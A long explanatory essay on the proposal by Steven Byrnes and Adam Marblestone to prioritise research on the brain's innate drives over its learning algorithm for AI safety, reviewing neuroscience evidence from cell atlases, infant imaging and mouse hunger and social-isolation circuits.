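# Studying Innate Drives Before the Cortex: A Proposal for Brain-Inspired AI Research

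## The proposal and the argument behind it

Some researchers in AI safety and neuroscience argue that brain research bearing on artificial intelligence should begin with innate drives, the hardwired circuits that make food pleasant to a hungry animal and leave most people troubled by another person's pain. The more common goal is to find out how the cortex, the part of the brain behind language and planning, can learn almost anything. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety and now works at the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, has argued for starting with drives at greatest length. Adam Marblestone, who has written on the theory of learning in the brain since the mid-2010s, agrees with much of his argument. Unlike Marblestone, Byrnes also hopes that nobody works out the cortex's learning algorithm until people know how to make a powerful AI safe.

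### Reward functions and learning algorithms

The argument's central distinction comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, its situation changes, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many trials, it comes to choose actions that bring more reward in the long run. Such a system has two separately designed parts. The reward function is the rule that computes the reward, and so determines how good or bad a situation counts as. The learning algorithm is the rule for updating the system in response to experience.

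A textbook learning rule makes the separation visible. Suppose the program keeps an estimate V(s) of how much future reward to expect from each situation s. When it moves from s to a new situation s′ and collects a reward r, it revises the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γV(s′) − V(s))

Here α sets the size of each correction, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The expression in parentheses is the reward prediction error, the difference between the outcome and the program's prediction. If a child with no expectation about a hot stove (V = 0) reaches for it and gets a burn worth −10, then with α = 0.5 and no later rewards, the new estimate is −5, and the child is slower to reach again. The reward function enters the rule only through r, so changing it to score burns at +10 would leave the rest of the rule unchanged.

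AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows the same separation on a larger scale. DeepMind used one learning algorithm for both chess and Go. The program played against itself, scored each finished game as a win, a loss or a draw, and adjusted a neural network (a large web of numerical connections) to win more often. A network trained on chess became superb at chess, and a second network trained on Go became superb at Go. Because the two games differ in their rules and boards as well as their scoring, Byrnes gives a cleaner example in which only the reward changes. If AlphaZero were rewarded for losing at chess, the same algorithm would get very good at losing.

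### Four regions of the brain

Byrnes and Marblestone think the brain has a similar layout, with learning in some regions and the source of reward in others. The cortex is the folded sheet that covers the two hemispheres, and neuroscientists associate it with perception, language and deliberate planning. The striatum lies deep inside each hemisphere and helps an animal select actions and form habits. It receives much of the brain's dopamine, a chemical messenger. Some dopamine neurons fire in a pattern that closely resembles the reward prediction error in the rule above, which is a large part of why neuroscientists take reinforcement learning seriously as a description of the brain.

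The hypothalamus, roughly the size of an almond, sits at the base of the brain and regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and sexual behaviour. The brainstem, just behind and below it, joins the brain to the spinal cord. It controls breathing, heart rate and reflexes such as vomiting, and contains most of the dopamine neurons that supply the striatum.

Byrnes groups the cortex, the striatum, the hippocampus (which stores memories of events) and the cerebellum (which helps coordinate movement) into a learning subsystem, which he estimates takes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain. He calls the hypothalamus and brainstem the steering subsystem because, on his account, they run circuits specified by the genome and send reward signals to the rest of the brain. He defines an innate drive as one component of the brain's reward function, and social instincts as the innate drives and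 reactions that concern other individuals. Different rewards would explain why squirrels learn to bury nuts while humans learn to deceive one another, even though the learning regions of the two species have much the same structure. Some neuroscientists and psychologists dispute the division, particularly the idea that the cortex begins life with no useful skills.

### What the proposal assumes about AI

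Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, including long projects without supervision. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes (2026) gives the example of founding a company and growing it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human help. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI that would learn and plan using algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Byrnes expects it within 5 to 25 years, though he has little confidence in either figure.

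He also expects large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, to stall before they become general in this sense, and the proposal relies on that forecast. In an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Marblestone concedes that if large enough language models can do without continual learning and an explicit model of the world, then Byrnes's picture of the brain has little relevance to AI safety. Language models improved quickly through 2026, and the forecast looks less plausible than when Byrnes first made it.

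Byrnes defines alignment as the engineering problem of building an AGI whose motivations are the ones its designers intended. He leaves open what those motivations should be. He uses "safety" to describe what the system does, so an aligned AGI could still cause a catastrophe if its designers chose its motivations badly.

Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that reduce a risk relative to those that increase it. It applies to anyone who can speed up one field relative to another, such as a funder choosing between two laboratories or a graduate student choosing a topic. It requires guessing how technologies will develop decades ahead, and Byrnes hopes only to do better than chance.

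### How the idea developed

Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) laid much of the groundwork in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*. At the time, machine-learning researchers tended to train a whole network on a single cost function, which measures how badly the network is doing. Training pushes this measure down, whereas reinforcement learning pushes reward up. Marblestone and his co-authors proposed that the brain uses many cost functions, that these differ between brain areas and change as a child develops, and that genes help to specify them. A newborn might have a crude face detector that responds to two dark dots above a line, and its output could teach a far more capable face-recognition area in the cortex.

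They also asked whether evolution had separated the brain's cost functions from its learning algorithm, and suggested why it might have. An improvement to a general learning algorithm would help every area of cortex that runs it, while a change to one area's cost function would fit that area to its job. Evolution could therefore improve either one without disturbing the other. They offered this as a hypothesis and left open whether the brain has such a separation and how it might implement one.

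The 2016 paper fits poorly with later work in two ways. Marblestone and colleagues allowed that some patches of cortex might compute the cost functions for other patches, so they did not place the brain's teaching signals only in the hypothalamus and brainstem. They also treated both halves as worth pursuing, and hoped that engineers would learn general-purpose optimisation from the brain, which is very close to the research that Byrnes would now like delayed.

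Byrnes, then an independent researcher, based an argument about AI safety on the division between learning and innate circuitry. He published it as a series of fifteen blog posts and announced its completion in May 2022 in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety series just finished*. One of his main theses there was that understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI is far easier than understanding the brain fully. He compared the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which many programmers can do without being able to explain how the trained network tells pictures apart. If he is right, researchers could gain this dangerous knowledge long before neuroscience is close to complete.

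In 2023 Byrnes applied the argument to connectomics, the mapping of neurons and the connections between them, and concluded that better maps would help the study of drives much more than the study of the cortex. Marblestone's essay in *Asterisk* then brought Byrnes's ideas to a wider readership. Marblestone divides modern AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and thinks researchers have largely mastered the first two but barely explored training signals. He expects neuroscience can still teach AI researchers something about training signals in particular.

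Byrnes revised the whole series in January 2026. In its final post, *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 15. Conclusion*, he rates research programmes by how much he would like to see them pursued. He gives five stars out of five to working out the circuits behind human social instincts and minus five to unravelling the brain's learning algorithms. In the revision he also added a four-star programme, designing reward functions for AI, arguing that reinforcement learning researchers have worked hard on how to maximise a reward and very little on what the reward should be.

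### The argument in five premises

Neither Byrnes nor Marblestone sets the case out as a formal argument, but it breaks down into five claims:

1. The brain divides into a part that learns within a lifetime and a part that is largely innate.
2. The innate part holds the drives from which concern for others grows, and researchers can find out how those drives work.
3. That understanding would help people make advanced AI safe.
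4. The brain's learning algorithm is the dangerous half, because knowing it could let people build a powerful AI before they can make one safe, and it is better found later.
5. Researchers can make progress on the innate drives without also advancing the learning algorithm.

Premises 1 to 3 give a reason to study drives. Premises 4 and 5 turn that reason into a recommendation about the order of research, on which Byrnes and Marblestone disagree. Marblestone calls for large brain-mapping projects and for new groups to study the brain's internal teaching signals, but he does not ask anyone to hold back work on the cortex. His own assessment even weakens the case for doing so, because if AI researchers have already mastered learning rules, there are fewer discoveries about the cortex left to withhold. Byrnes thinks instead that the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning that AI researchers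 have not yet invented, and that it accounts for most of human intelligence.

In the abstract of a Foresight Institute talk, *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, he describes the outcome he fears and considers likely: future researchers will know how to make a powerful brain-like AGI but not how to make it care for people. A programmer in that position would have a working learning algorithm but no reward function, and would have commercial reasons to choose one that rewards something like profit.

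Someone who rejects premise 4 might still favour more work on drives because so few people do it. Byrnes has the impression that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward and practically none directly on what its reward function is. He gives no count, and the claim is probably too strong. Marblestone describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on hypothalamic circuits that make mice find isolation unpleasant and seek company, and from David Anderson's at Caltech on circuits that control mating. Both bear on what the brain finds rewarding, even if neither laboratory would describe its aim as working out a reward function.

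Premise 5 has the thinnest support so far. In the series' final post, Byrnes calls the two questions "more-or-less" independent. His example is that an experimenter can study how rats learn without a full list of their drives, using only one thing rats like, such as cheese, and one they dislike, such as an electric shock. This shows that people can study learning without understanding drives, but the proposal depends on the converse, that they can study drives without uncovering how learning works.

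Byrnes also admits that the two can overlap. He would like someone to check his neuroscience carefully and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has. But he gives the task only three stars, partly because many parts of it come uncomfortably close to the learning algorithm. He is therefore reluctant to fully encourage the most important test of premise 1.

### What the proponents do not claim

Byrnes thinks other people may well build brain-like AGI, and he wants a plan in place before they succeed. He does not recommend building it.

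In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, Byrnes describes two routes to an AI with acceptable motives. On one, designers choose specific goals and try to instil them more or less directly. On the other, they work out the circuits behind human social instincts and build an edited version into the AI, rather than copying the instincts unchanged. He would presumably remove schadenfreude, rage and the lust for power, among others. He believes the circuits behind schadenfreude and those behind compassion for friends are separate enough to turn one down and the other up, but he warns that such edits would have side effects and that other good and bad drives may be impossible to separate. He recommends work on both routes for now, since they can share methods and nobody knows whether either is feasible. Marblestone also wants to borrow the brain's way of teaching itself without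 reproducing it exactly.

Neither Marblestone nor Byrnes says that the right drives would be enough. Marblestone cautions that even a perfect understanding of how the brain steers itself might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence. Byrnes sees an earlier problem, because the AI would differ from every human in several ways. It would probably not grow up with a human body in a human community, it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain has real ones, and its designers would probably understand only part of the relevant circuitry. He suggests that they could realistically hope to understand the 20 per cent of that circuitry that produces 80 per cent of human social behaviour.

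That rules out the simplest argument for safety, that the AI will behave as people do because it is like a person. Designers would instead need an account of how innate drives and life experience combine to produce moral intuitions, detailed enough to predict the effects of changing either one. Byrnes says that this account would fill a textbook and that nobody has written it.

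## Does the brain divide into a part that learns and a part that is innate?

Researchers can explain how innate drives combine with experience only if they can tell the two apart in the brain. Premise 1 is that they can, and that the division lies between Byrnes's learning subsystem and his steering subsystem. If the cortex held many innate preferences or concepts of its own, researchers looking for human drives would have to search there too, and could hardly avoid studying how it works.

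### What "learning from scratch" means

Byrnes gives the exact definition in the second post of his series, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, which he updated in January 2026. A brain region learns from scratch if its output at first helps the animal no more often than chance would, and becomes useful only through learning within that animal's lifetime. An artificial neural network with random connections starts out this way. So does the hippocampus, considered as a store of memories, because it has nothing to recall until the animal has experienced something. Byrnes proposes that the whole cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum are memory systems in this sense, though far more elaborate.

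The definition allows for much innate structure. The genome can specify the rule that changes the connections, the rule that computes the output at each moment, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns and at what age. Engineers similarly build convolutional networks, a standard design for recognising images, to detect small local patterns anywhere in a picture. That built-in structure speeds up training, but the network still recognises nothing until it is trained. Byrnes would say that the cortex learns from scratch even if it ran 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places, although he doubts that it does.

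This division differs from nature versus nurture. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can judge whether a song sounds right but has no instructions for singing one. A learning algorithm could work out how to sing it by trial and error. Every bird of the species would end up singing the song, and a naturalist would rightly call it innate, even though each bird had to learn it.

The proposal also resembles the triune brain, an idea the neuroscientist Paul MacLean and the astronomer Carl Sagan popularized in the 1960s and 1970s. MacLean described three layers that evolved one after another. The oldest was a "reptilian" brain made of the brainstem and the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. Next came a limbic system, which included the hypothalamus, hippocampus and amygdala. The neocortex, the six-layered part of the cortex, came last. Biologists have since rejected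 this history because the earliest vertebrates already had forerunners of all three layers half a billion years ago.

Byrnes agrees that MacLean was wrong, and sorts brain regions by whether they learn rather than by their evolutionary age. He therefore groups the hypothalamus with the brainstem, and the striatum and hippocampus with the cortex. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, adopt his division on the same basis. They note that even fruit flies have a learning region, the mushroom body. They also count compassion and curiosity among the innate drives, so the steering subsystem covers more than base urges.

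### Evidence that the cortex learns

Much of the case for a learning cortex rests on similarities between its areas. Adults use different areas for vision, hearing, movement and language, yet all of them contain similar cells in a similar arrangement. Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that every area runs roughly the same algorithm. If it is right, the areas must come to do different things mainly because they receive different inputs and training signals. A general learning algorithm would explain how this happens. Similarly, engineers have trained networks of a single design, the transformer, to produce text, images, music and robot movements. Byrnes says he cannot see how a uniform cortex could work if it did not learn from scratch.

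The cortex is only approximately uniform. Most of it has between three and six layers, and Glasser and colleagues distinguished 180 areas in a 2016 map. Byrnes treats these differences as different settings of one algorithm. He points out that the cortex changes gradually from three layers to six, which would be strange if three-layer and six-layer cortex ran unrelated algorithms.

Even if he is right about that, similar cells do not show that the cortex starts out untrained. Two neural networks can have the same design even if one has random connections and the other has already been trained. Some researchers think the cortex is like the trained network, and that evolution did the training. Deciding between these possibilities requires evidence about how the cells are connected.

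Byrnes finds evidence for a part that learns in pattern separation, in which a very large number of small neurons combine incoming signals in many different ways. Later neurons can then use whichever combinations prove informative. The human cerebellum has about 50 billion of these small neurons, more than half the neurons in the brain. The genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, so it could hardly specify every connection to them. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the equivalent wiring. If the mixing is random at a fine scale, later neurons have to learn what each combination means.

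This argument is stronger for the cerebellum than for the cortex. A neuroscientist who commented on Byrnes's post accepted it for the cerebellum and the fly but rejected it for the cortex, where neighbouring input cells have similar properties and connect to the next layer in specific ways.

Evidence from newborns is also consistent with Byrnes's hypothesis. In a 2023 paper that he cites, Blumberg and Adolph, who have no stake in his proposal, argue that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head and limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. They also think developmental psychologists have often credited the cortex with behaviour that the brainstem produces. Newborns' behaviour is hard to interpret, though. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music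 also make them stick out theirs.

Byrnes says his own confidence comes mostly from years of assuming that the cortex learns from scratch, trying to explain facts about psychology under that constraint, and repeatedly finding explanations that satisfy him. This is weak evidence for anyone else, because a flexible framework can yield satisfying explanations even if it is false.

### Two visual systems

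If the cortex does learn from scratch, innate reflexes cannot depend on it. A mouse has to run the first time it sees an expanding dark shape overhead, because the shape is often a bird diving at it. The mouse's visual cortex may eventually learn to represent such shapes, but experience determines which neurons do so. Genes therefore cannot specify a connection from those neurons to the cells that start an escape.

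Mammals have a second visual system that avoids the problem, the superior colliculus at the top of the brainstem. Its detectors work without prior learning. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects approaching birds connects directly to one that makes the animal run. Marblestone writes in Asterisk that the superior colliculus responds to hardwired cues for faces and motion, and could use them both to trigger reflexes and to build training signals for the cortex. Taste and smell also have separate routes to the two subsystems. In fruit flies, odour signals go to both the mushroom body and the lateral horn, a region that Byrnes regards as part of the fly's steering subsystem.

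Neuroscientist David Linden's book *The Accidental Mind* treats the brain's duplicate sensory processing as a clumsy design that evolution never corrected. Byrnes thinks an engineer would include it deliberately. The duplication would be expected if the cortex learns from scratch. However, an animal might benefit from having both a fast, crude detector and a slower, more precise one even if both were innate, so the duplication does not establish that the cortex starts out untrained.

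### How much of the brain learns

Byrnes estimates that the cortex and striatum make up about 80 per cent of the human brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10 per cent. He used to put the whole learning subsystem at 96 per cent, the figure that *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports. He lowered it to "more than 90" in July 2024 after deciding that the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and the pallidum, which is next to the striatum, did not wholly belong to the subsystem.

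Byrnes also compares species by the telencephalon's share of the brain. The telencephalon is mostly cortex and striatum, and it makes up 87 per cent of the brain in humans, 79 in chimpanzees, 77 in certain parrots, 51 in chickens, 45 in crocodiles and 22 in frogs. He concludes that flexible, recognisably intelligent behaviour needs a very large learning subsystem. The ranking fits that conclusion, but it would be the same if the telencephalon of a clever species were full of innate skills.

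### What the cell atlases found

In 2023 two groups published catalogues of the cell types in the whole mouse brain. For one of these, *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues measured gene activity in about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the brains of 55 mice. A computer program grouped nuclei with similar activity and kept splitting the groups as long as at least three marker genes separated them. This produced 4,998 clusters, 97 per cent of them neurons. The group then measured gene activity across thin slices of another mouse's brain to find where each type sits. For each small structure, they counted the types needed to account for 95 per cent of the mapped material. The midbrain had the most, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla in the lower brainstem.

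Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) reached a similar result with different methods in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*. They kept about 4 million of the 7 million cells they profiled and sorted them into 5,322 clusters. They found 517 clusters of excitatory neurons in the entire cortex, including the hippocampus, and 1,431 clusters of excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain. The cortex is 4 to 15 times larger than the other major structures, and they profiled far more cells from it, so heavier sampling of the midbrain and hindbrain does not explain the difference.

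Chen and Macosko, who both worked on Langlieb's atlas, turned this pattern into a claim about how the two subsystems grow. They plot the number of cell types in each mouse brain region against the number of neurons there, and describe the relation as a power law:

T ∝ N^k

T is the number of types, N is the number of neurons, and k is the slope of the line when both axes are logarithmic. According to Chen and Macosko, k is below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. For example, if k were 0.2 in the learning subsystem and 1.2 in the steering subsystem, ten times as many neurons would mean about 1.6 times as many types in the first and about 16 times as many in the second.

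Chen and Macosko's explanation is that a learning region gains capacity by repeating a standard unit, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network by adding connections, while each innate behaviour needs its own machinery. Swallowing, for example, requires a circuit in the medulla that contracts dozens of muscles in sequence and coordinates them with breathing to keep food out of the airway. They compare such circuits to "business logic", the code in tax software that handles one specific rule after another.

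The preprint is not independent support for Byrnes, because Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the subsystem concept and for help during the writing. They also thank Marblestone for conversations. The cell counts are independent, since two large teams collected them without setting out to test his idea. Yao and colleagues' own interpretation is close to his. They suggest that the lower part of the brain mainly handles survival, such as feeding and reproduction, and that the upper part mainly handles adaptation to circumstances, including cognition.

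But the two groups disagree about how evolution produced the pattern. Yao and colleagues think the survival circuits have changed little and cell types in the upper brain have diversified faster. Chen and Macosko think steering regions keep gaining new cell types, while learning regions mostly add more cells of existing types.

The counts also depend on method. The review *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* lists another whole-mouse-brain atlas with only 308 clusters. Yao and colleagues warn that some of their clusters may not be true cell types. They also sorted midbrain and hindbrain cells more finely than the rest to make up for poor samples, which may have raised the counts there. They found that individual cortical areas contain more types than many small structures in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Types in the hypothalamus and brainstem also resemble one another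 more closely than cortical types do, which fits poorly with Chen and Macosko's description of them as highly discrete.

Counting cell types cannot show what a region does. Both atlases describe gene activity in adult mice, which does not show whether a circuit worked at birth, what it computes or how much its connections change with experience. A repeated structure does not prove learning either, since a camera chip that applies one fixed filter at every point of an image is also made of many copies of a few parts. The atlases fit the division well, and would have counted against it if they had found the most specialised cells in the cortex, but they cannot show that the cortex learns from scratch.

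### Innate organisation in the cortex

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think that the mind contains many specialised modules built in by evolution, and Byrnes expects them to reject the idea that the cortex starts out useless. The best evidence for their view comes from brain imaging of infants, especially of their responses to faces.

Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy*, scanned awake infants while they watched films of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. Adults have several patches of cortex that respond more to faces than to anything else. In the youngest infants, aged two to five months, three of the four patches the researchers examined already showed this preference, including one in the frontal lobe that adults use to judge other people. Infants seldom lie still,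 and only 33 gave enough usable data for this part of the analysis.

An earlier scanning study, *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, found separate regions for faces and natural scenes at four to six months, in a layout very similar to that of adults. The researchers concluded that the layout is either innate or the product of a few months' development. They leaned towards a limited role for visual experience, because people blind from birth also develop regions of visual cortex that respond to particular categories.

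Farroni, Chiarelli and colleagues (2013), in *Infant cortex responds to other humans from shortly after birth*, measured blood flow in babies one to five days old and found a response selective for moving faces in the temporal cortex on both sides. The review *Face detection mechanisms* describes a study that recorded electrical activity from the scalps of babies one to four days old and found a selective response to face-like patterns. The researchers traced part of the signal to the cortex, though scalp recordings locate activity only roughly. The review also reports that scans of one-month-old monkeys showed only a broad, unselective response to faces.

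A defender of learning from scratch can easily explain the results in older infants, since by Byrnes's count a three-month-old has had 4 million waking seconds of experience. The results in newborns are harder to explain, but the superior colliculus could be passing a face signal to the cortex. *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* raises the possibility that an inborn face detector outside the cortex initially shapes the cortical face areas. Marblestone and his co-authors proposed a similar arrangement in 2016. In people blind from birth, the large-scale wiring of the cortex, which Byrnes accepts as innate, might determine which patch receives information about faces or places through hearing and touch.

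The neuroscientist who commented on Byrnes's post raised a related difficulty. Even when experimenters keep an animal's eyelids closed so that it never sees anything, neurons in its visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles. Lines and edges have existed for as long as eyes have, so animals could surely benefit if evolution prepared the cortex for them. Byrnes's post allows for learning before birth, partly from retinal waves, which are bursts of activity that spread across the eye before it can see and might serve as practice data.

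That allowance makes the hypothesis difficult to refute, because almost any early skill could be attributed to learning in the womb. Byrnes's definition also concerns whether a region's output is useful, while scanners measure whether its activity is selective. A decisive test would have to show that some helpful behaviour in newborns depends on the cortex and arises without practice. In the exchange that followed, the commenter accepted that a program learning from scratch might end up working much like the cortex, but still doubted that a real brain could manage if it started with nothing.

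The disagreement matters most to Byrnes's proposal in the case of social drives. Face areas in the cortex appear in much the same place in nearly everyone, so the genome might be able to connect a drive to that location without specifying what any single neuron there will represent. Some of what makes faces matter to people might then depend on the cortex's innate layout, and research on the hypothalamus and brainstem alone would miss it.

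### Learning in the hypothalamus

The steering subsystem changes with experience too. Stagkourakis and colleagues (2020) found that male mice become more aggressive after repeatedly winning fights, and that the change involves stronger connections onto cells in the ventromedial hypothalamus, a region that drives attacks. *Traumatic Stress Induces Prolonged Aggression Increase through Synaptic Potentiation* (Nordman, Ma and Li, 2020) found that electric shocks to the feet made mice more aggressive and strengthened connections from the medial amygdala to the same part of the hypothalamus, both for at least a week. *Early‐life environmental enrichment reduces anxiety and induces sex‐dependent neuroplasticity* (Muniz, Nani and colleagues) found that stimulating surroundings early in life caused lasting changes in hypothalamic cells that make oxytocin and vasopressin, hormones involved in social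 behaviour.

Byrnes discusses the fighting mice and does not think they contradict his view. He compares the strengthened connection to a counter in a computer program, which records how many fights the animal has won and raises its aggression to match. A learning algorithm adjusts thousands or millions of numbers and generally works better when it is bigger, but enlarging a counter would achieve nothing. He takes the same view of how the superior colliculus realigns its maps of sight and sound when an animal wears prism glasses that shift the visual scene. He guesses that this needs only about eight adjustable numbers, though he admits that he does not know the details.

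This reply works if the changes are that simple, but recent work on aggression leaves some doubt. *Familiarity Gates Socially Transmitted Aggression via the Medial Amygdala* describes mice that become more aggressive after watching a familiar mouse fight. A system that treats familiar and unfamiliar fighters differently must use more than a count of victories. The difference may come entirely from the amygdala, with the hypothalamus receiving only a summary, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether watching a fight directly strengthens the connections onto hypothalamic cells. If those connections turned out to store separate reactions to many individual animals, Byrnes's distinction would be hard to defend. So far the evidence is compatible with a few adjustable settings.

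### Networks and disputed borders

Luiz Pessoa, a neuroscientist at the University of Maryland, rejects assigning mental functions to particular parts of the brain. In his book *The Cognitive-Emotional Brain*, he argues that emotion and cognition both arise from interactions among widespread networks, so no region is simply emotional or cognitive. *Neural Field Continuum Limits and the Structure–Function Partitioning of Cognitive–Emotional Brain Networks*, a largely critical discussion of the book, accepts this general picture but argues that Pessoa offers little on how to measure or predict what networks do. *The embodied brain* similarly argues that animal brains do not separate easily into emotional and cognitive components.

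Some imaging results fit this view. *Common and distinct neurofunctional signatures of dynamic naturalistic emotion regulation strategies* describes programs trained to tell from brain scans which of two strategies people were using to manage their emotions. Programs that used the whole brain did better than those limited to single regions.

Byrnes can accept most of this. He expects both subsystems to take part in almost everything an adult feels or decides, and his division is not between emotion and cognition. An adult's guilt, for example, would involve concepts the cortex has learned and reactions the brainstem produces. Scans showing activity all over an adult brain therefore do not show which parts had useful outputs before learning began.

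Pessoa's objection is stronger against the claim that drives are located in the steering subsystem. One reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might come from how the cortex is organised, for instance as an urge to make better predictions. Byrnes replied that signals from the cortex certainly help determine reward, and that it is "a little bit arbitrary" whether to assign the connection carrying them to the cortex or to the brainstem. In the cases he has seen, grouping it with the brainstem made more sense. But if many drives depend on such connections, researchers will have to trace them well into the learning subsystem to understand the reward function.

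The border is least clear around the amygdala and the pallidum. Byrnes assigns one part of the amygdala to the cortex and another to the striatum, so on his account both learn from scratch. Yao and colleagues sorted cells by gene activity and found that the striatum-like parts of the amygdala and the rear of the pallidum group closely with the hypothalamus. Neurons in these regions are highly similar to those at the front of the hypothalamus. The medial amygdala, whose connections grew stronger in the shocked mice, is one of the striatum-like parts.

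Byrnes originally included the pallidum in the learning subsystem. He now thinks that parts of it are extensions of the brainstem and that the rest could belong to either subsystem, while Chen and Macosko place it in the steering subsystem. The disputed regions are small, so reclassifying them hardly changes the estimate that more than 90 per cent of the brain learns. They matter far more for studying social instincts, because the medial amygdala helps control how a mouse treats other mice. A researcher tracing those instincts would have to study it whichever subsystem it belongs to.

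## Innate drives and the circuits that produce them

Neuroscientists have traced several drives in mice to particular groups of cells, most of them in the hypothalamus. Hunger is the best understood, and over the past dozen years laboratories have also found cells that control parenting, mating and the urge to seek company. These findings do not establish Premise 2, that the innate part of the brain contains the drives from which human concern for others grows, because no laboratory has yet mapped such a circuit in a person.

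### What counts as a drive

A reflex produces a particular action or bodily change, as when a mouse runs from a dark shape overhead. An innate drive instead makes a situation good or bad for the animal, which can then learn different ways to reach or avoid it. A thirsty rat will learn to press a lever for water, although it has no instinct to press levers. A practical test for a drive is therefore whether an animal will learn something new, or work, to satisfy it.

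Emotion words do not correspond one-to-one with drives. "Guilt" and "loneliness" name experiences that mix bodily reactions, thoughts and memories, and one word may cover the effects of several drives, so there is no reason to expect a separate circuit for each word. When neuroscientists describe an isolated mouse as lonely, they mean that it finds isolation unpleasant and seeks out other mice.

The genome can specify a drive but not a goal such as getting out of debt, which depends on learned concepts like money and interest. The same goal can also serve different drives, since one debtor may fear losing a home and another may be ashamed of owing money to a brother. Learning that the debt has been cancelled would end the goal, whereas information alone does not end hunger.

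### Hunger

The neurons behind hunger, called AgRP neurons after the agouti-related protein they release, lie in the arcuate nucleus, a small area at the bottom of the hypothalamus. When an animal goes without food, its levels of leptin (a hormone from fat) and ghrelin (a hormone from the stomach) change, and these neurons gradually become more active. Silencing them makes mice stop eating, according to *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*. Food in the gut makes them less active through other hormones, and *Incretin receptor agonism rapidly inhibits AgRP neurons to suppress food intake* identifies one of these, GIP, as necessary for the effect.

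The sight or smell of food also quietens the cells within seconds, often before the animal takes a bite. Researchers did not understand how cells that fall silent at the start of a meal could make an animal eat. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, tested whether the cells' earlier activity had a lasting effect. They used optogenetics, which gives chosen cells a gene for a light-sensitive protein so that researchers can switch the cells on or off with light. They switched on the hunger cells of well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then turned off the light and offered food. The mice ate almost as much as they did after an overnight fast.

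A single minute of light was enough to raise intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. Longer stimulation raised it further, up to a ceiling at about 30 minutes, and the amounts fitted a simple curve:

F(t) = F₀ + (F_max − F₀)(1 − e^(−Kt))

F(t) is the food eaten after t minutes of stimulation, F₀ is the amount eaten without stimulation, F_max is the maximum intake, and K sets how quickly intake approaches that maximum. Chen and colleagues concluded that the hunger signal builds up somewhere downstream of the cells until it reaches a maximum. Waiting 30 minutes after stimulation to provide food reduced the effect only modestly. Later work attributed the lasting signal to neuropeptide Y, which the cells also release.

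The mice also worked for food. After an hour of stimulation, they averaged 223 presses on a lever that delivered pellets and 28 on a lever that did nothing. This shows that hunger is a drive and not just a feeding reflex. Thirst worked differently. Mice licked at water 508 times while light switched on their thirst neurons and 3 times without it, but an hour of stimulation did not change how much they drank afterward. If two drives as similar as hunger and thirst use different mechanisms, researchers cannot assume that findings about one drive will hold for another.

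In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) switched on the hunger cells of mice and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward. With no food present, the average dopamine level did not rise. When food appeared, the dopamine response was much larger than usual, while the response to cocaine was smaller. The hunger cells act on dopamine neurons indirectly, through another part of the hypothalamus, the paraventricular nucleus. This roughly halves how often the dopamine neurons receive inhibitory signals, from 1.32 to 0.62 per second. When the researchers silenced the dopamine neurons only as a mouse approached food, the mice approached as often as before but ate much less.

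These results help to explain seemingly conflicting findings from earlier experiments, some of which found that activity in the hunger cells is unpleasant and others that it is rewarding when the animal can eat. Bacharach and colleagues think both are right, because hunger feels bad in itself and also makes eating more rewarding. In reinforcement-learning terms, the reward function seems to take the animal's internal state as an input, so the same pellet gives a hungry mouse more reward than a fed one.

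However, the mice's dopamine response to a new chocolate-flavoured pellet was modest at first, even with the hunger cells switched on, and grew substantially once they had experience of the food. Because the reward prediction error includes the learned estimate V(s′) as well as the reward r, a response to the sight of a familiar food probably reflects learning. Even for the best-mapped drive, then, the signal that researchers measure mixes innate and learned responses.

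### Loneliness

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, asked whether the need for company works like hunger. Marblestone cites work by this group, which is from Catherine Dulac's laboratory. They took adult female mice from cages shared with their siblings, housed them alone for up to five days, and measured how much contact they sought in a ten-minute reunion. They chose females because males might have fought or mated. The longer the isolation, the more contact the mice sought, and an hour together was enough to satisfy the need after five days alone. All six strains tested showed this rebound, but its strength varied widely, which points to a genetic influence.

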